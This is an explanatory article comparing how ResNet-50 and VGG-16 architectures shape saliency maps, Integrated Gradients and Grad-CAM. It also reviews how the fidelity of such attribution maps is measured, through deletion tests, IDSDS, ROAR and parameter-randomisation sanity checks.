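# How the architecture of convolutional image classifiers affects saliency maps and Grad-CAM

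## What are saliency maps and Grad-CAM, and which parts of a network do they depend on?

An image classifier takes a photograph and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "airliner". Through most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which compute these scores using a long chain of layers and millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell the reason for a score just by reading those numbers. An attribution map is an attempt to explain the classifier's output by rating how important each pixel or region of the image is to it, usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph.

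Saliency maps and Grad-CAM are two well-known kinds of attribution map. Grad-CAM's original paper had 31,032 citations on Google Scholar in July 2025, according to *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025). Both methods rely on gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to some quantity in the network measures how fast the score changes as that quantity changes. Software computes it by running the image forwards through the network and then working backwards from the score, one layer at a time. Any layer on that backward route can affect the map.

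### One image through ResNet-50

He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers of learned weights, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained it on 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, divided into 1,000 classes.

The input is a grid of 224×224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer, a convolution, slides a small filter, here 7×7 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The layer has 64 such filters, and each produces its own grid of values, called a feature map. The filters move two pixels at a time, a stride of two, which halves the grid's width and height to 112×112. A max pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, again with a stride of two, which reduces the grid to 56×56.

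Next come 16 blocks of three convolutions each. After every convolution, batch normalisation rescales each channel. During training it takes the mean and variance from the current batch of images; in a finished network these are constants, so the operation is just a multiplication and an addition. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, supplies the nonlinearity. Around each block runs a residual connection, which adds the block's input x to its output:

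$$y = F(x) + x$$

He and colleagues wanted this addition because very deep plain networks trained badly. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than the plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), while residual connections brought the 34-layer network down to 25.03%. The addition also changes the backward route. A gradient can travel through the "+ x" and bypass the block's convolutions altogether. (Where a block changes the size of the grid or the number of channels, ResNet-50 puts a small convolution on the bypass too.)

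Three of the blocks have a stride of two, so the grid shrinks to 28×28, then 14×14, then 7×7, while the number of channels grows. The last block outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 values. Each of the 49 positions corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square of the photograph, but its receptive field, the region that can influence it, is much larger.

The classification head first applies global average pooling, which replaces each 7×7 map with its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns these into 1,000 logits, the raw class scores. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The fully connected layer therefore receives the average strength of each feature but not its location in the grid.

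### VGG-16 ends differently

VGG-16 is a year older. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it with 13 convolutional layers, which use 3×3 filters and a stride of one. Only its five max pooling layers shrink the feature maps. VGG-16 has no residual connections or normalisation.

| Grid | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | input only | 2 convolutions, 64 channels |
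| 112×112 | 1 convolution, 64 channels | 2 convolutions, 128 channels |
| 56×56 | 3 blocks, 256 channels | 3 convolutions, 256 channels |
| 28×28 | 4 blocks, 512 channels | 3 convolutions, 512 channels |
| 14×14 | 6 blocks, 1,024 channels | 3 convolutions, 512 channels (usual layer for Grad-CAM) |
| 7×7 | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels (usual layer for Grad-CAM) | output of the last max pooling |
| no grid | mean of each map, then 1,000 logits | 4,096 units, 4,096 units, then 1,000 logits |

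VGG-16 flattens its last 512 maps into a list of 25,088 numbers without averaging them, then passes the list through three fully connected layers. The first of these layers has about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, while the entire head of ResNet-50 has about 2 million. Each position in each map has its own weights, so VGG-16's head, unlike ResNet-50's, can treat a feature in the top left corner differently from the same feature at the bottom right.

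### Maps that run the gradient back to the pixels

The saliency map came first. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class logit $S_c$ with respect to every pixel value, ignored the sign, and kept the largest of the three colour channels k:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A saliency map measures how strongly a class's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, the class's score before softmax, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

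Sensitivity is not the same as contribution, however. A classifier can react sharply to a change in a pixel that added almost nothing to the score. Input×Gradient is the simplest repair. It multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, as in the formula that *Robust Explainability* (2021) gives:

$$A^c = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} \odot x$$

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. There is a small catch in "zero". The preparation of images for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 subtracts the mean of the training images, so a value of zero stands for an average colour and not for black. A pixel of exactly that colour gets no attribution, however much the classifier depends on it.

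A worse problem is that gradients can vanish where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency map and Input×Gradient both give x no credit at all, though x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image x′, typically black, to the actual image:

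$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients measures how much each pixel contributes to the change in output between the baseline and the image. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, while a saliency map needs one. Its results also depend on the baseline. For example, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black.

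The saliency map, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients all use a gradient that passes through the whole network: the head, every block, every strided convolution, the pooling, and the first filters. Simonyan and colleagues worked out that a ReLU lets the gradient through only where its input was positive, and that a max pooling layer sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value in the window.

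So any layer can affect the saliency map, but only through the function that the layers jointly compute. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if two networks give identical outputs for all inputs, their input gradients are also identical, even if their architectures differ. Architecture matters for these maps because it shapes the function that a network computes after training.

### Grad-CAM stops near the end

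Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass early. Their method takes the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last, and computes the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to each value in them. It then averages that gradient over all Z positions of a map to get a single weight for the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) \Big/ Z$$

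Finally it adds up the feature maps with these weights and drops the negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The resulting map shows which grid cells contain active features that tend to raise the class score. The map is only 7×7 for ResNet-50 and 14×14 for VGG-16, so software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

In ResNet-50 the gradient passes through only the average pooling and one fully connected layer, while in VGG-16 it passes through three fully connected layers and the last max pooling. Omae and Takahashi write out the derivative for heads with several dense layers as a product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive ReLU units set to zero. In VGG-16 the weight of a feature map therefore depends on which of the 8,192 hidden units in the head are active for that image. The gradient also differs between positions within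 one map, and the averaging step discards these differences. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight places that the classifier did not use as a result. The averaging doesn't cause this problem with a head like ResNet-50's, because the gradient is the same at every position.

The earlier layers still matter to Grad-CAM because they compute the feature maps, but Grad-CAM doesn't account for how they do so. It relies on the assumption that a value in the top left of the grid concerns the top left of the photograph. Draelos and Carin consider this assumption about the architecture acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. It would fail for a version of ResNet-50 whose last layer produced every feature map mirrored left to right. The means of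 the maps would not change, so every class score would stay the same, and so would the saliency map, but Grad-CAM would highlight the wrong side of the picture.

Grad-CAM maps also depend on the layer used. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for a ResNet changed little between most neighbouring layers and changed more across layers that shrink the grid. Grad-CAM was much worse at telling classes apart when it used layers further from the output.

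### Methods that use only inputs and outputs

Some methods need no gradient. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one portion of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. *RISE* (2018) covers many portions at once. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), it draws thousands of coarse random masks, enlarges and shifts them slightly, and runs the classifier on each masked image. A pixel's importance is then roughly the average prediction over the masks that left it visible.

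*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) groups explanation methods by which parts of the network they use. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients are "white-box" methods, which send gradients through the full network. Grad-CAM is a "gray-box" method, and occlusion and RISE are "black-box" methods. Black-box methods work on any classifier, whatever its layers, but they are slow, typically needing thousands of runs for one explanation. They also feed the classifier images with parts missing, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the training data contained no such images.

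### Looking right and being right

A heatmap's fidelity is how well it reflects what the network used, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. A map can have either without the other. For example, a heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph is plausible, but it may not reflect what the network used. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, observe that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal that the model relies on an unintended shortcut.

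Selvaraju and colleagues found such a shortcut when they fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search. The network reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Maps that highlighted stethoscopes would have looked more sensible but would not have revealed the shortcut. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

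Much of the early evidence for Grad-CAM concerned plausibility or localisation (how well a map falls on the object a human has marked). Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 crowd workers and asked which of two objects each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a version of the saliency map that also discards negative gradients at each ReLU. This is a fair test of whether people can tell which class a map depicts, but it cannot establish fidelity. Draelos and Carin recount experiments that bear on fidelity, in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's parameters or trained a network on random labels. Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Input×Gradient still produced convincing maps. The plain saliency map and plain Grad-CAM passed these checks, but passing rules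 out only the most severe kind of failure.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested fidelity directly by comparing each map with the result of occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. They may be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and occlusion is an imperfect measure of fidelity for the reason Sundararajan and colleagues give.

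Localisation scores have a similar weakness, because they penalise a map for marking the background even when the classifier used the background. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, Integrated Gradients also marks part of the leaf.

### Why the same two networks keep appearing

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the saliency map on a smaller network of their own, with an error rate of 39.7%, rather than on VGG-16 or ResNet-50. Later researchers probably tested on those two networks mainly because it was convenient. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models publicly, and Selvaraju and colleagues took their VGG-16 ready-trained from a public collection. ResNet-50 belongs to the family that won the ImageNet competition in 2015, and it was more accurate than VGG-16, with a top-1 error of 22.85% against 28.07% in the comparison by He and colleagues.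 Common software libraries include ready-trained copies of both. Once a few papers had reported results on these networks, other researchers needed to use them too in order to compare results. The habit has lasted. In 2024, Muzellec and colleagues tested three networks and put the results for a version of ResNet-50 in the main text.

The two networks are a reasonable pair to compare because they differ in their heads, how they shrink the grid, normalisation and residual connections. But they differ in all of these at once, so when a method does well on one network and badly on the other, we can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

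A good result on either network also doesn't justify using the same method on other networks. ResNet-50 has a head that suits Grad-CAM, so checking the method there doesn't show that it works on a medical classifier that flattens its feature maps. Some networks replace parts of the head, for instance with a support vector machine, and Omae and Takahashi had to derive new formulas to make Grad-CAM maps for them. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) compared ImageNet models with a deletion test and found that some design choices consistently improve the correctness of attributions across a wide range of methods.

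A method's failure on a new network may also be hard to notice, because most people will not check a map that looks fine. An odd-looking map means either that the classifier relies on something odd or that the method has failed on this architecture, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the two.

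## How can the fidelity of explanations be compared between networks?

If an attribution map marks a dog's ears, there is no independent record of how much the classifier relied on them, so researchers have to measure fidelity indirectly. Most do this by changing the image. Removing a region should change the class score if, and only if, that region mattered to the classifier. It is already difficult to compare two attribution methods on one network this way, and comparing two networks is harder because they may also react differently to the removal itself.

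### Deleting pixels in order of importance

The incremental-deletion test ranks the pixels or patches of an image by their attribution, deletes them in that order, and records the class score after each step. "Deleting" means overwriting them with something uninformative, such as zeros or a blurred copy of the image. With a good map, the score falls quickly when the most important pixels are deleted first and slowly when they are deleted last. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the score rise quickly.

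Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used a typical version of this test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They took the 30 patches with the highest average attribution in each image, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how far the class probability fell. They averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, describes two faults in this test. One is that the score may fall just because images with holes are unlike the training data, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues raised about occlusion.

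The other fault is that the result depends on how confident the network is. Suppose there are two networks with two classes each, and the second network's logits are always half those of the first. They make the same decision on every image, and their saliency maps differ only by a factor of two, so the maps must be equally faithful. Suppose also that in the first network the correct class's logit leads by 6 on the intact image and by 2 after a deletion. The probability of the correct class then falls from 0.998 to 0.881, a drop of 0.117. In the second network the lead falls from 3 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.731, a drop of 0.222. An incremental-deletion test would therefore give the two networks different scores for the same explanation.

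Böhle and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing only the 250 images that a network classified correctly with the most confidence. But Hesse and colleagues point out that those images may not represent the rest.

### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unfamiliar images that deleting pixels creates. After each round of deletions, the researcher retrains the network on images with the same share of pixels missing, so that the test images resemble its training images. If accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels must have contained information that the network cannot get from the remaining pixels.

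Retraining takes a lot of computation, because every attribution method deletes different pixels and so needs its own retrained network at every level of deletion. A comparison of 23 methods at five levels would take 115 networks. The methods are also no longer explaining the same network, which Hesse and colleagues consider an obstacle to a fair comparison. The confidence problem remains too, so they don't regard ROAR as suitable for comparing architectures either.

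A subtler problem is that the holes can give away the answer. If a method correctly finds all the pixels of a bird and deletes them, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, which counts against a method that had found the right pixels. Mutual information between the class C and the mask M, the pattern of deleted pixels, measures this leak:

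$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a method always deletes the left half of the image for one and the right half for the other. Then H(M) is 1 bit, H(M | C) is 0, and the class can be identified from the mask alone. The mask leaks no information about the class only if the choice of what to delete is independent of the class.

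### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to avoid all of these problems. It works as follows:

1. Divide every image into a 4×4 grid of 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on ordinary training images, but in half of them overwrite one randomly chosen patch with zeros, that is, with the average colour.
3. For each test image, compute the logit of its labelled class, first with the image intact and then with each patch deleted in turn. The 16 drops in the logit are the reference for how important each patch is.
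4. Compute the attribution map for the intact image and add up the attributions inside each patch.
5. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 attribution sums and the 16 logit drops, and average it over all test images.

In symbols, with N images x_n, target logits f, attribution maps A and patches p_m:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big\langle A(x_n)_{p_m} \big\rangle_m,\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{p_m}) \big\rangle_m \Big)$$

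The score runs from −1 to 1, and a random map would average about 0.

Here is an example with four patches instead of 16:

| Patch | Attribution sum | Rank | Logit drop | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and with n = 4 patches the correlation is

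$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

The map separates the two important patches from the two unimportant ones but gets the order wrong within each pair.

Ranking the drops in the logit when patches are removed, instead of comparing their sizes, corrects for differences in confidence between networks. Halving a network's logits halves every drop but keeps their order, so the score stays the same. Fine-tuning on images with a random patch missing brings such images into the network's training distribution, and because the patch is random, the mask carries no information about the class. One fine-tuned network is enough to test every attribution method.

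Step 2 deletes a patch from only half the training images so that the training set matches the test. The test compares the intact image with each of 16 damaged ones, so it uses the intact image 16 times for each use of an image missing a particular patch. Deleting one of 16 patches from half the training images gives the same 16 to 1 ratio.

### What ResNet-50 scores

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50 and the same methods' scores on other deletion tests. FunnyBirds is a synthetic dataset of birds whose individual body parts researchers can remove.

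| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Incremental deletion | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.576 |
| Saliency map | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.517 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |

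(Compare scores within a column, not across columns, except for the first two, which use the same scale.)

Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline, which is an image of random pixel values, scored best on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.255. It beat the version with a zero baseline even though the test deletes patches by setting them to zero. Grad-CAM scored nearly as well. These correlations are low, so even the best map gives only a rough idea of which patches the network depends on. Networks designed to be explainable can do much better.

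Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scores 0.342 and Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline scores 0.261. Fine-tuning lowers Grad-CAM's score by about a third but hardly changes that of Integrated Gradients. The overall order of the methods is similar with and without fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.89), so researchers could skip this step if they only want to rule out bad methods, but not if they want to find the best one. Hesse and colleagues don't explain why unfamiliar images favor Grad-CAM in particular. Its lead is even larger under incremental deletion, which produces the least familiar images.

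The tests also disagree about the sign of the attributions. Earlier work had found that maps improve when one ignores the sign and uses absolute values. Under IDSDS, using absolute values lowers the score of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline from 0.196 to 0.111. Hesse and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the usual way of running incremental deletion, which computes the map once, for the intact image, and keeps using it even when most of the image is gone. When they recomputed the map after each deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did best in incremental deletion too. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, also did badly under IDSDS, lowering the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.049.

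### How far the score can be trusted

Most of the arbitrary choices in the procedure have little effect on the results. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, and the rankings of methods correlated at 0.996 or more. When patches were overwritten with random values instead of zeros, the ranking correlated at 0.99 with the original, and with a heavy blur it correlated at 0.96. The number of patches matters a little more. The ranking with 16 patches correlated at 0.93 with the ranking for 4 patches and at 0.90 with the ranking for 64. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which is too close together to be of much use for comparing them.

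A more serious worry is that fine-tuning produces a different network from the one people want to explain. It does seem to change the network's behaviour only slightly:

- **Accuracy.** ResNet-50 went from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact images. With the most damaging patch missing from each image, it went from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that some of the original network's errors were a reaction to the blank square and not to the missing information.
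- **Outputs.** The probability of the target class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50. The difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was 0.133.
- **Grad-CAM maps.** The average difference was 0.047 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, and 0.193 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

I would not call the original and fine-tuned networks interchangeable on this evidence, but they are much closer to each other than two networks with different architectures are.

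The score is also limited by its design. It measures only how a map distributes attribution between patches, so a map can highlight the wrong pixels within the right patch without being penalized. The test also deletes only one patch at a time. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its "dog" score if at least one ear is visible and 0.4 if the nose is visible. Deleting either ear doesn't change the "dog" score, because the other ear is still there, while deleting the nose lowers it by 0.4. Single deletions would therefore rank both ears below the nose, although the ears together contribute more. Hesse and colleagues accept this because any explanation simpler than the network itself has to leave something out.

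Deletion may not remove a patch's influence completely, either, because a blank patch can still affect the output through its shape and position, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) note in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. Their alternative, DiFull, arranges four images in a 2×2 grid, runs each through the convolutional layers separately, and gives each its own classification head. The class score for one image then cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution that falls on those three is definitely wrong. No deletion test can offer this certainty, but DiFull only tests whether attribution falls on the correct image, and its results only apply to a network with an altered head.

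Rao and colleagues also object to comparing methods that explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the head, while a saliency map explains every layer. When they applied methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared. Grad-CAM's lead over the saliency map on ResNet-50, 0.236 to 0.127, may therefore be due as much to the layer where each method is applied as to its formula.

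### From comparing methods to comparing networks

IDSDS scores a method on a network, not the network as a whole. To compare two networks, Hesse and colleagues run a range of methods on both and judge attributions more correct on the one where most methods score higher. By this standard VGG-16 does better than ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 does worse. They use the same procedure to study depth, width and normalisation.

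To compare two networks fairly, a researcher needs to explain the same output of each, either the logit or the softmax probability. Some software includes the softmax in the network and some leaves it to the training code, so a researcher can end up explaining probabilities for one network and logits for the other. On ResNet-50, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the score of almost every method.

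Rank correlation also ignores how much patches differ in their effect on the logit. In the four-patch example, swapping C and D lowered the score exactly as much as swapping A and B, though C and D hardly affect the logit. A network that relies on one small part of the image will have many patches like C and D, whose order is close to arbitrary. Its maps could score lower than those of a network that uses the whole image, even if both sets of maps were equally good at finding the patches that mattered. A small gap in IDSDS between two networks is therefore weak evidence of a difference in fidelity. The evidence is much stronger if the gap appears across many methods and several related networks.

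### Randomising the network instead of the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image fixed and randomised the network's parameters. The parameters store what a network has learned, so a map that stays the same after they are randomised cannot be explaining what it learned. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, block by block from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A further test compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

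The saliency map and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed maps dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

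Architecture can produce convincing maps without any training at all. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a tiny network with a single 3×3 filter w, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, a has the same value everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the gradient. A random filter therefore gives a map that traces the edges of objects, much like an ordinary edge detector, which has no classifier behind it.

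Later researchers have questioned how informative the parameter test is. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the attributions keep their signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that the results depend on the data. Both the saliency map and guided backpropagation passed on its tasks, in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation, but that some of the behaviour depends on how the randomisation is done.

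Binder and colleagues made the most damaging criticism, which is that noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of the similarity between the original map A and the new map B is SSIM, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also near zero and they pass the test easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why saliency maps do so well on it.

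They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same. In a ResNet, randomising the convolutions of one block leaves its residual connection intact, so the output is approximately the sum of a randomised part and an unchanged part:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated. The maps also hardly changed, because most of the attribution passed through the residual connection. VGG-16 has no residual connections, but some structure in its maps also survives randomisation, because strongly active features in the lower layers tend to contribute strongly whatever random weights follow them. The amount of change to expect therefore depends on the architecture, so a smaller change doesn't show that one network's maps are worse than another's.

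The randomisation test also conflicts with the deletion test. Guided backpropagation does badly when the parameters are random, yet it clearly beat the saliency map, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients in the blurred-patch test. Both results could be right, because guided backpropagation may pick out the outlines of prominent objects, which classifiers usually need, without containing much information about the particular classifier. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because a map that never changes is useless for debugging a network, but a map that changes more is not necessarily better.

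### Why the measures disagree

Conflicts between fidelity measures extend beyond randomisation and deletion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperforms leading methods on existing measures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a correlation measure called μFidelity were all poor predictors of how useful maps were to people in practice. This last result is weak evidence about fidelity, though, since a faithful map can still be too confusing to help anyone.

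Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested two common measures of fidelity on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to several kinds of transformer. For each image, Faithfulness Correlation repeatedly deletes random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of each set's attributions with the resulting change in output. The average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Faithfulness Estimate deletes pixels in steps. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer.

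These results are a good reason to distrust scores computed with these settings, but they don't rule out the measures themselves. For Faithfulness Correlation, Nishankar and colleagues deleted 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and to save computing time they did this only 20 times per image instead of their software's default of 100. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the spread they observed between images was 0.22 to 0.25. They also took absolute values before scoring, which discards the signs that mattered under IDSDS. Their statistical test checks for a ranking of methods that holds across all eight networks, so it would find nothing either if the measure were pure noise or if the best method really differed between networks.

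Better settings would not remove all of the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which is how much of the score survives when only the marked region remains, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the score falls when only the marked region is removed. Suppose one map for the imaginary dog classifier marks the left ear and another marks the nose. The left ear alone keeps 0.6 of the score and the nose alone keeps 0.4, so the ear map is better on sufficiency. But deleting the left ear doesn't lower the score, while deleting the nose lowers it by 0.4, so the nose map is better on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree even though there is no measurement error and the classifier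 is fully known.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Anyone applying it has to choose which changes to the input to test, which responses count in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, and justify those choices by what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which single region a network can't do without has good reason to use IDSDS. Finding out whether a region would be enough by itself requires a different test, and the two tests may favour different networks.

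## When does Grad-CAM show what the classifier computed?

Deletion tests estimate a heatmap's fidelity from the network's inputs and outputs, and two reasonable tests can disagree. No estimate is needed if the classification head is simple enough that the class score is a sum with one term for each position in the last feature maps. A heatmap can then display those terms exactly. Grad-CAM does this for ResNet-50 but not for VGG-16, because the two networks have different heads.

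### Heads that average each feature map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. CAM only works on a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. In such a network the score of class c is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

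Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects feature map k to class c, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, but it has one term for each grid position. CAM displays those terms:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM produces the same map by differentiation. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the Z positions, so its weight for feature map k is also $w_k^c / Z$.

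Draelos and Carin proposed a third method, HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each feature value by its own gradient:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

Skipping the gradient averaging makes no difference with a pooled head, so Draelos and Carin conclude that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. The maps differ only by the factor 1/Z, which disappears when software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. They also omit the bias, which is the same for every image and so doesn't help explain a particular one.

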